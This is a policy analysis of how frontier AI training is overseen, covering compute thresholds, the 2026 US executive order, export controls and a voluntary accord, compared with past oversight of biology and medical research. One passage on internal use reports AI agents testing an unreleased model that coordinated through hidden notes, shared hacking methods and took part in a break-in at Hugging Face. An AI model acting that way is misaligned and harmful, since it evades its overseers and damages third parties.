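The leading developers would still be above the line. If frontier runs continued to grow fivefold a year, they would be about 37 times as large after 27 months. The gap would contain developers two years behind. Whether this matters depends on the danger. If the main worry is a new and unexpected ability, the largest runs are the ones to monitor. But a model that can help make a biological weapon will be just as helpful when ten times as many organisations can afford to train it. Defenders may have better protection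 by then, particularly against hacking, where they can use newer models to find and repair weaknesses.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. It requires them to consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, which is strange, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to do that. Raising the threshold makes sense if cheaper chips let many ordinary companies train above 10^26 operations while the most worrying models are far larger. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that a regulator with few experts would then spread its attention too thinly. The EU's power to designate individual models below its threshold is a much better way to cover capable models trained with less compute, as long as officials learn about them in time.

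### Modified models and shared training runs

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Under the FRONTIER Act, the compute of the original run counts towards the modified model. So if a small company fine-tunes a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the result is probably a frontier model. It is much less clear whether the company becomes a frontier developer, since it didn't do the original training. If it does, a two-person start-up could have to publish risk assessments for a model whose training it knows little about. Otherwise, nobody has to assess how the changes affected the model.

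Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. This protects small companies from duties they could not meet, but it also excludes fine-tuning that takes little compute and can remove a model's safeguards.

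An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate threshold for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, if they cost at least $5 million in compute. The final law does not mention distillation. CSIS links the early threshold to the alarm over the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and points out that a developer might make a small, powerful model by another technique. A Michigan bill would instead cover a developer that had spent more than $5 million on one model and more than $100 million on all its models within a year, which would count spending on the many experiments behind a cheap final run.

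The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders extend to modified copies of a dangerous model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. They probably would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

Spreading a training run over several data centres makes no difference under a law that counts the operations used to train each model, but it would matter under a rule that applies to individual sites. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump has revoked, required reports on very large computing clusters and defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre. An owner could have avoided reporting a cluster by dividing the chips between two data centres, though a developer would still have had to report a large enough training run.

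Thresholds are harder to apply when independent companies share a training run. Suppose three companies each contribute 4 × 10^25 operations to one model. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 puts the model above the federal bill's threshold, but the bill does not specify which of them trained it. Even if all three are treated as having trained it, each would count only its own revenue and spending, and might stay in a lower tier than a single company doing the same work.

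### Foreign developers

A general law can cover foreign companies that do business in the country. The U.S. House bill applies to developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese company that offered a frontier model to American customers would have to publish a report and disclose serious incidents. The EU AI Act likewise applies to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based, though making foreign companies comply is a separate difficulty.

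Thresholds create another gap. All three models above 10^26 operations in the CSIS count came from American companies. Chinese developers have fewer chips and a stronger reason to use less compute, so a model from China could be only months behind the frontier and still fall below the American threshold.

### Research and work for the state

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for research, but its threshold protects academic work because few universities could pay for a run of 10^26 operations. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly excluded accredited universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.

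The EU AI Act excludes models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research and development, and it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. These exemptions make sense in a law about products but would be a serious flaw in one about training, because every frontier model begins as a research project. A company could also describe months of internal use as research. A narrower exemption could require researchers to stay below a compute threshold and keep the model out of the company's commercial work.

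Government projects are a larger gap. The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Emergency orders and outside assessments depend on that definition, so they would largely not cover dangers from lawful military use. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for national-security reasons may also postpone its public report if it gives the report to the Commerce Department.

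Legislators have practical reasons for these exemptions. Publishing details of a secret model could help an enemy, and a civilian regulator may not have the clearances to inspect it. But a government laboratory could train a model as dangerous as any company's. Funding rules can still cover an exempt laboratory, because a legislature can attach safety reviews to its budget and a ministry can write them into a contract. However, the ministry may care more about getting the model than about reviewing it. The Pentagon, for example, used its contracts to press Anthropic for fewer restrictions.

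### The five actors under a general law

The university group, Actor A, uses fewer than 10^26 operations in its training runs and has no duties under the FRONTIER Act or the state laws. If runs this small need oversight, the easiest way to provide it is through the group's grant.

Actor B, which has only private capital, becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run above the threshold. If it has earned $6 billion and spent $15 billion on AI development in the past three years, it is in the highest federal tier and needs an independent verification organisation.

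Actor C has the same duties for the same reasons, and would still have them if it gave up its defence contract. The contract may reduce oversight of its military work, because lawful federal activity is exempt.

The FRONTIER Act probably does not cover Actor D, since the government laboratory sells nothing and works for the state. Only the agencies and legislators who control the laboratory's budget can impose a safety review.

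Whether the FRONTIER Act covers Actor E, the foreign company that publishes its weights, depends on how many operations it used to train its latest model. If it used 2 × 10^26, it would have duties under the Act when it made the weights available to Americans. If it reached the same ability with 6 × 10^25, it would have the full set of duties in the EU and none under the Act.

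## Oversight of private developers without a licensing law

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other general law on frontier AI, but in June 2026 the US government temporarily kept two privately funded companies' best models from the public. It used a third route, which needs neither public money nor a licensing law. Officials ask developers to cooperate voluntarily, and if a developer refuses, they can use powers Congress granted for other purposes, such as controlling exports. Actor B, the imaginary company with only private capital, has no grant or contract to lose, but it probably has foreign customers and staff, so an export order could hurt it badly.

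### The reporting order of 2023

An earlier use of this route, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, did cover training. Developers had to give the Commerce Department the results of safety tests on their most powerful models and report computing clusters large enough to train them, according to SC Media's *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals*. They also had to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The department proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained such models.

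These duties applied regardless of who paid for the training, but developers did not need permission, so the order was much closer to registration than to licensing. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued.

Some voluntary testing continued. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not make the testing public or include every frontier company.

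### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration changed course in spring 2026, after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that future models should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. An early draft of an executive order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, while companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The White House called off a signing in May, after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly warned the president that the order would slow innovation.

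On 2 June, Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. It may then let the government review the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may help choose those partners.

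The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet it.

All of this is voluntary, and the order authorises no compulsory licensing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic welcomed the order. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

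### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did block a release. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the letter covered access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by any foreign person, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The two models use the same underlying technology, but Fable has more safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

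The letter followed a warning from Amazon. Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could do the same things. Hoefer (2026) reported in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that at least one security researcher who had seen the work thought it was ordinary defensive research. The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders had little way to judge who was right.

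The letter's legal grounds were a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on items that might reach a foreign country's military intelligence. Applying them to a model was new, and Commerce had not previously treated access to a model as an export. When someone abroad uses Fable, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answers are sent abroad. Hoefer thinks that rules written for sending files or data fit this situation awkwardly.

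On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic promised in return to do more to find and fix security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity involving its models, and to work with officials on security for current and future releases. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. An order about two finished models therefore gave the government some influence over models that Anthropic had yet to release.

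### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave access to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

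OpenAI complied with a request rather than an order, but the government had just forced a rival's two best models off the market, which gave OpenAI good reason to agree. Other companies seem similarly wary. In July industry representatives told Politico that they wanted a formal process but were afraid to press the White House for one, in case it responded with export controls. PYMNTS reported that an adviser to several frontier developers described them as "walking on eggshells".

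### The unpublished framework of August

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. On 4 August the White House went through the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

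Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. While a model was under review, the developer would keep it in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. Various officials would take part in the review, with no single agency in charge.

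Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that does not justify hiding the rules on who is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that classified criteria might leave developers unable to tell in advance whether a model qualified. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, companies that missed the briefings are even worse off and may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

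The framework leaves out open-weight models, including those of Actor E, the imaginary foreign company that publishes its weights. A voluntary review would probably not have covered E anyway. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have little reason to care about. The exclusion is a problem for American companies that release their weights, because customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some of these companies do not know whether they could submit a model.

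### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of SpaceX, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company would set up internal controls and a team to check that they worked, use an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends) "during training and deployment", according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*.

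Trump's support for independent auditors was a change. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" and that officials had distrusted the assessors' politics. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Several signatories had already promised to use independent evaluators.

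In October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then published a statement with the accord's first deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the statement as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance, also by 31 January.

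Dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, before anyone had examined a model.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics with very different politics call the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) argued that the order had really set up involuntary approval, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected something more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done.

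The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest case. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing system and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to the steps' combined effect. In its account, the government decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, and the treatment of Anthropic showed every other developer what might happen if it refused. The Center also fears political favouritism in the choice of trusted partners. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

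The administration describes its policy differently. The June order rules out compulsory licensing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, said in May that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. In September Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in October that the people at the labs had to accept responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

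According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to impose permits without a statute, which partly supports the administration. But this shows only that such a system would be unlawful, and courts don't get the chance to rule when a company complies because it fears an export order.

The critics are right that oversight amounted to licensing in June and early July. The letter to Anthropic literally required a licence, and OpenAI waited for clearance much as an applicant would. The critics' case is weaker for the later measures, since a developer can ignore the August framework or leave the accord without any stated penalty. The export order also bound only one company.

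### Compared with a statutory licence

| | Licence under a statute | June export controls | August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | In published law and regulations | In an unpublished letter | Partly classified, the rest unpublished | Written by each company |
| Who is covered | Everyone above a threshold | Anthropic, for two models | Developers of certain closed models, if they volunteer | Six companies |
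| Reasons | Regulator explains a refusal | Given to Anthropic privately | No known duty to give any | No government decision to explain |
| Deadline | Fixed period for a decision | None | Up to 30 days for review | Dates for setting up controls, none for finishing audits |
| Appeal | Hearing or court review | In practice, negotiation | The June order creates no right to sue | None |

The table describes a well-drafted licensing law, and a bad one could leave out reasons or a prompt appeal.

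The informal route has been fast. Anthropic's models were under full export controls for 14 days and partial controls for four more, and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days. A regulator working through formal applications would struggle to match that speed. Speed is valuable if a newly released model turns out to be dangerous, and Congress had provided no emergency power designed for that situation.

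Developers can't plan for a rule that officials make up case by case. Hoefer observes that each decision becomes a precedent, and that the precedents can add up to a rule before anyone has debated it. The June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models to cover and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role. Ten days later Commerce acted, when even a company that had read the order closely would have expected the NSA to do so.

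Voluntary rules can also become harder to refuse over time. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers take part in the reviews, participation may become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts and customers expect of a responsible company. A developer that skipped the review might then find it harder to defend itself after an accident. That risk could eventually put pressure on developers that never volunteered, though the pressure would depend on lawsuits filed after the harm was done.

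### Training and internal use

Almost all of these measures concern who may use a finished model. The 30-day review comes just before release to trusted partners, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before releasing it, so a 30-day review would have left about five months of internal use without any check.

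The break-in at Hugging Face shows why those months matter. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced it to early May, when AI agents in a test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents then shared partial hacking methods and divided up the work. A review before release would have come too late to prevent this.

Some of the 2026 measures do affect internal use. For two weeks, the export controls prevented Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 without a licence, but this was a side effect of a rule about nationality. The August framework would limit employees' access during a review, but the limit would begin only when the developer hands the model over.

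The accord goes further on paper, because its controls are supposed to operate during training. If the six companies carry it out well, an outside auditor could examine how a developer monitors a model months before release, a check that neither the June order nor the export controls provided for. But each company will write its own minimum standards, and the accord gives no official the power to reject them or to stop a training run that falls short. Unlike the 2023 order, it also does not require a company to tell the government that a run has begun.

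## Research fields that have tried both approaches

The American measures of 2026 are too new to show how either kind of oversight works over many years. Biology and medicine have much longer records. In four fields, governments have tied some rules to public money and applied others to everyone.

| Field | Rules tied to public money | Rules for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | US guidelines of 1976 | Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 1977 |
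| Human embryos | US limits on federal funding | Britain's licensing Act of 1990 |
| Dangerous pathogens | US policies on risky experiments | US Select Agent Program, Canada's licensing law |
| Research on people | US Common Rule | Maryland's law of 2002 |

### Recombinant DNA: guidelines for those with grants

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. They often put it into E. coli, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some feared they might accidentally create a new epidemic disease. Scientists called for a pause in some experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how to continue safely. In June 1976 NIH, which funds medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines that required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more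 dangerous.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the guidelines at first bound only research that NIH paid for. Other federal agencies soon made them a condition of their own funding, but companies spending their own money could legally ignore them. A scientist who found a private backer could do the same, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* pointed out in 1978.

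Congress tried to close this gap and failed. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories, and one approach was to halt all the research until the risk was assessed. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor. A much milder bill in 1980 would only have required people not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it either. Some members wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists to regulate themselves or preferred to leave the matter to local governments.

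NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a law, partly because NIH could revise them more easily. By 1978 experience had shown that the original guidelines were stricter than necessary, and NIH relaxed them that year, twice in 1980, and again in 1981, when it exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of E. coli. Congress would have struggled to amend a detailed statute that often.

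### What companies did without a legal duty

Accounts differ on whether companies had to follow the guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to follow them. Johnson describes industry's compliance as voluntary, and so did the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. It noted in 1981 that NIH could not enforce the guidelines against industry. The voluntary account fits better with Congress's repeated attempts to extend the guidelines.

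The Office had seen no evidence that companies were breaking the guidelines and knew of no harm to health or the environment. But officials who cannot demand records or inspect laboratories will not find many violations. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, provides better evidence. They surveyed the heads of all 312 biosafety committees registered with NIH and heard from 261. Each committee reviewed experiments at its own institution. Universities with federal grants had to have a committee, while companies could choose whether to have one.

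Only about half of the companies working with recombinant DNA had registered a committee. Those that had were stricter than the public institutions. 73% of the company committees had adopted emergency plans, compared with 41% of the public ones, and 66% monitored their workers' health, compared with 30%. Half of the company committees had adopted tighter rules than NIH required, compared with a fifth of the public ones.

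This is good evidence that private money does not make a laboratory careless, but much weaker evidence that voluntary rules work, since the survey did not reach the other half of the industry. Companies that registered were probably more careful to begin with.

A legal duty did not guarantee compliance either. Montana State University had to follow the guidelines, but officials did not formally set up a committee until December 1986, several years after the research began. The following June, a professor injected genetically altered bacteria into 14 elm trees on campus, days after applying for a federal permit and without waiting for an answer. The committee heard about it in July. It later decided that the NIH guidelines probably didn't cover this experiment, though the rules on pesticides did. GAO thought that other universities could easily have similar problems. In its survey, 35% of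 the heads of public committees and 26% of the heads of company committees thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing their approval was going on without their knowledge.

Companies had good reasons to comply with the NIH guidelines. If a recombinant organism injured someone, the Office of Technology Assessment expected the court to look first at the guidelines to decide whether the company had been negligent. A company that had ignored them would almost certainly be found negligent. Companies also hoped to sell medicines, so they had to keep the FDA's confidence. The FDA required a new application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even if it was identical to a drug already on the market.

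The fears of 1975 did not come true. The National Library of Medicine notes that no one accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen in three decades of this research. Neither the work the guidelines covered nor the private work they missed was therefore very dangerous. As GAO recognised, an excellent safety record is weak evidence of good oversight if the technique was fairly safe anyway.

### Cambridge makes the guidelines law

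Some residents of Cambridge, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), were alarmed by the research the two universities planned. The city set up a review board, which heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

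The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, regardless of who funded it. The city council passed it on 7 February by nine votes to none. It banned the most hazardous class of experiments. Laboratories had to follow the NIH guidelines, train all their staff, and check whether the altered organisms resisted common antibiotics. A city committee reviewed every proposal and visited the sites. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

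The council wrote few containment rules of its own. It did add one requiring experiments in high-containment laboratories to use host organisms that NIH had certified as unlikely to survive outside. Otherwise, the ordinance relied on the NIH guidelines and any later amendments, so the law could change as the science did. This partly answers Fredrickson's worry about inflexible laws. But when NIH moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the city's committee still had to approve the experiment.

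In 1981 the city extended its rules, mainly to cover companies that wanted to manufacture with recombinant DNA. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that companies would have to help pay for the enforcement staff. Biogen, a young biotechnology company planning to move to the city, had already told the Crimson that it would be happy to follow the NIH guidelines.

After Biogen came, many others followed, and the Boston area became the world's leading centre for biotechnology. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strictest such ordinance in the country unexpectedly made Cambridge a good place for business. Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, also finds that local rules helped the industry. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* explains that lenders and property developers would pay for laboratories only if they expected the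 work to remain legal, and clear rules reassured them.

It is hard to know how much the rules contributed. Biotechnology companies had an obvious reason to settle near Harvard and MIT, and might have done so without the rules. But Cambridge shows that a strict local law does not necessarily drive an industry away, even when companies could easily move to a town without one.

The permits are also cheap. Cambridge still requires them for research and manufacturing, and each new applicant must present to the city's committee. An undated guide, Triumvirate's *Cambridge Recombinant DNA Permits*, lists an annual fee of $1,200 for a facility with more than 40,000 square feet of laboratory or manufacturing space, or at most three cents a square foot. Staff time and safety equipment cost much more, but a company following the NIH guidelines voluntarily would pay for most of that too.

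### Human embryos in the United States and Britain

The US Congress limited public funding for embryo research for a different reason: it wanted to avoid paying for work that many taxpayers object to on moral grounds. Since 1996 the health department's annual budget has included the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which forbids spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos but does not restrict private money.

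Limits on federal funding for embryo research led scientists to find other money. In 1998 James Thomson, at the University of Wisconsin, isolated human embryonic stem cells with funding from a company, Geron, in a laboratory separate from his federally funded one. In 2001 the Jones Institute, a fertility centre in Virginia, reported that it had created embryos solely to obtain stem cells. Some states ban such research, but federal law did not restrict it when it was privately funded. As a result, the agencies that would normally have supervised the most controversial work could not do so.

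Some oversight developed without federal money. In 2005 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published guidelines for research with embryonic stem cells. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes the guidelines as widely applicable and particularly influential abroad. They relied on universities, journals and private funders choosing to adopt them.

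Britain also began with voluntary oversight. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a body to license clinics and researchers that agreed to take part. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made licences compulsory. Anyone who creates, stores or uses a human embryo outside the body needs one, whether in a public hospital or a private clinic. Each research project needs its own licence, which lasts up to three years, and the regulator must be satisfied that the project needs embryos. No licence can let researchers keep an embryo alive for more than 14 days. Working without a licence can bring two years in prison, and breaking the 14-day limit can bring ten.

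The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, oversees more than 100 fertility clinics but only about 20 research projects. It inspects clinics at least every two years, and their fees pay for most of its work. It rarely suspends a licence, but did so in March 2024 at the Homerton Fertility Centre in London, after problems with frozen embryos that affected 38 patients.

How long a licence takes depends mainly on whether the regulator has already decided whether to allow that kind of work. Kathy Niakan, a biologist in London, applied in September 2015 to edit the genes of human embryos and had permission by February 2016. Two teams that wanted to put human DNA into animal eggs applied in November 2006 and waited until January 2008, because the Authority first consulted the public on whether to allow such work. A regulator of AI training would probably have similar delays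 with the most novel runs.

The two countries handled one group of fertility techniques differently. From the late 1990s, an American clinic injected material from donors' eggs into the eggs of women who had repeatedly failed to have children. Some of the resulting children carried DNA from the donor as well as from their parents. The FDA did not step in until 2001, when it told clinics they would need its permission to continue. In Britain, Parliament voted in 2015 to allow a related technique for preventing inherited disease. The Authority licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and has to approve each patient. Doctors there reported the first eight births in 2025. British families waited much longer, but the regulator had examined the method before anyone was born from it.

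Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of research outside oversight being more adventurous than research under it. The funding ban was partly responsible, because it kept the research out of public programmes, where it could have been supervised.

### Dangerous pathogens

American policies on risky experiments with pathogens have mostly followed the pattern of the 1976 guidelines. A 2014 policy required institutions to review seven kinds of experiments with 15 listed pathogens and toxins if the results could help someone cause serious harm. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) confirms that institutions with no federal money for life sciences were exempt, though "strongly encouraged" to do something similar. The July 2026 policy repeats that phrase.

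Oversight that applies only to federally funded research leaves a substantial gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Some of those private laboratories receive federal money, so the uncovered share is probably smaller.

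Besides these policies, the United States has a law that covers everyone. In 1996, after a man with links to white supremacists tried to obtain plague bacteria from a supplier, Congress regulated the transfer of 42 pathogens and toxins. It tightened the law after the anthrax letters of 2001. Under the resulting Select Agent Program, every laboratory that holds a listed agent must register with the government, and staff with access must pass background checks. The law calls this registration, but it is in effect a licence, because a laboratory needs the government's approval before it may hold the agent. The list had 68 agents and toxins in 2024. Parker (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, told the Senate that the program was the only part of the American system backed by the force of law.

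A company that holds anthrax but takes no federal money has to register with the Select Agent Program, secure its laboratory and have its staff checked. The program also restricts a few kinds of experiment, but the company was exempt from the 2014 policy's review of risky experiments. If the company instead modifies a seasonal flu virus, which is not on the program's list, neither the program nor the federal funding rules apply. A list of agents is clear and easy to enforce, but it can miss a harmless-looking organism that an experiment makes dangerous. A compute threshold for AI has much the same strength and weakness.

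Local licences can cover research that funding rules miss. Boston requires annual permits, regardless of who funds the work, for all high-containment laboratories and for laboratories that work with recombinant DNA above the lowest safety level. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the virus that causes COVID-19, and NIH asked why it had not been told in advance. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and did not need to tell NIH, but that the city's health commission had approved the work.

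A spring 2024 survey of 541 biosafety and biosecurity professionals and researchers, 520 of them in the United States, gives some idea of current practice in different sectors. Among those who answered the question, 52% at government institutions said their workplace did research covered by the 2014 policy, as did 38% at academic institutions and 17% at commercial ones. For experiments that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, the figures were 16% in government and 23% in both academic and commercial workplaces, and the sectors did not differ significantly.

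On these figures, private companies were not doing riskier work than publicly funded institutions. But the survey went to members of a professional association and to contacts for committees registered with NIH, so it would probably have missed any private laboratory without biosafety staff. Also, only 29 people in the commercial group answered the first question.

Companies were less likely to go beyond the rules. Only 27% of respondents at for-profit institutions said their workplace reviewed experiments outside the 2014 policy, compared with 46% at public institutions and 52% at private non-profits. The companies in GAO's 1987 survey may have been stricter because the public was nervous about recombinant DNA at the time and the industry had yet to sell much.

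Academic respondents to the survey also found the Select Agent licensing rules about as hard to administer as the funding policies. But they rated their institutions' financial support higher for the Select Agent rules, at 2.9 on a scale of one to five, than for the 2014 policy (2.1) or the policy on pandemic pathogens (1.8). Institutions seem to find money for duties that carry legal penalties and leave the others to staff who are already busy.

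Canada has gone further by applying one law, the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, to universities, companies and government laboratories alike. Since December 2015, the Act has required almost anyone who works with a pathogen that can cause human disease to hold a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada. There are roughly 1,000 licences. Work with the most dangerous agents also requires a security clearance.

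Licence holders in Canada must report accidents that expose staff to a pathogen, and the agency publishes the national totals. The Congressional Research Service points out that no single American body collects such reports, because the duty to report depends on the pathogen and on who funds the work. As a result, nobody can calculate whether private American laboratories have more accidents than public ones. Data that allow this comparison may be the most useful thing a universal rule provides, and registration with a duty to report could provide them without requiring anyone to get permission.

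### Research on people

American protections for research subjects grew out of abuses in publicly funded work. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Congress responded in 1974 with a law on research ethics, and in 1991 most federal agencies that fund research on people adopted a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule. Researchers funded by these agencies must normally get informed consent and approval from an institutional review board.

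A company that wants to sell a new drug has to follow the FDA's rules on consent and review, whoever pays for the trial. These rules are similar to those for publicly funded research, and they cover much of the private research that could physically injure someone. The private studies that neither set of rules covers are largely those not needed for product approval, including many by internet companies.

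In January 2012, Facebook ran a week-long experiment on 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. People who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote very slightly gloomier posts themselves. Facebook and researchers from Cornell University published the results in June 2014, to widespread anger that users had not known about the experiment. Cornell's review board had decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run it and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

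The measured effect was tiny, but nobody outside the company had checked beforehand whether the experiment might harm users who were already depressed. Facebook introduced a stricter internal review later that year to protect its reputation, since it had no grant to lose and no product awaiting approval. That motive works only when the public finds out about an experiment, and the public found out about this one because Facebook chose to publish it.

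Maryland had closed the gap on paper ten years earlier, with a 2002 law requiring anyone who conducts research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whatever the source of the money. Like Cambridge, Maryland applied existing standards for publicly funded work to everyone. Researchers need approval from a review board, which may belong to a university or work for a fee. The state did not set up a licensing agency, but its attorney general can go to court to stop violations.

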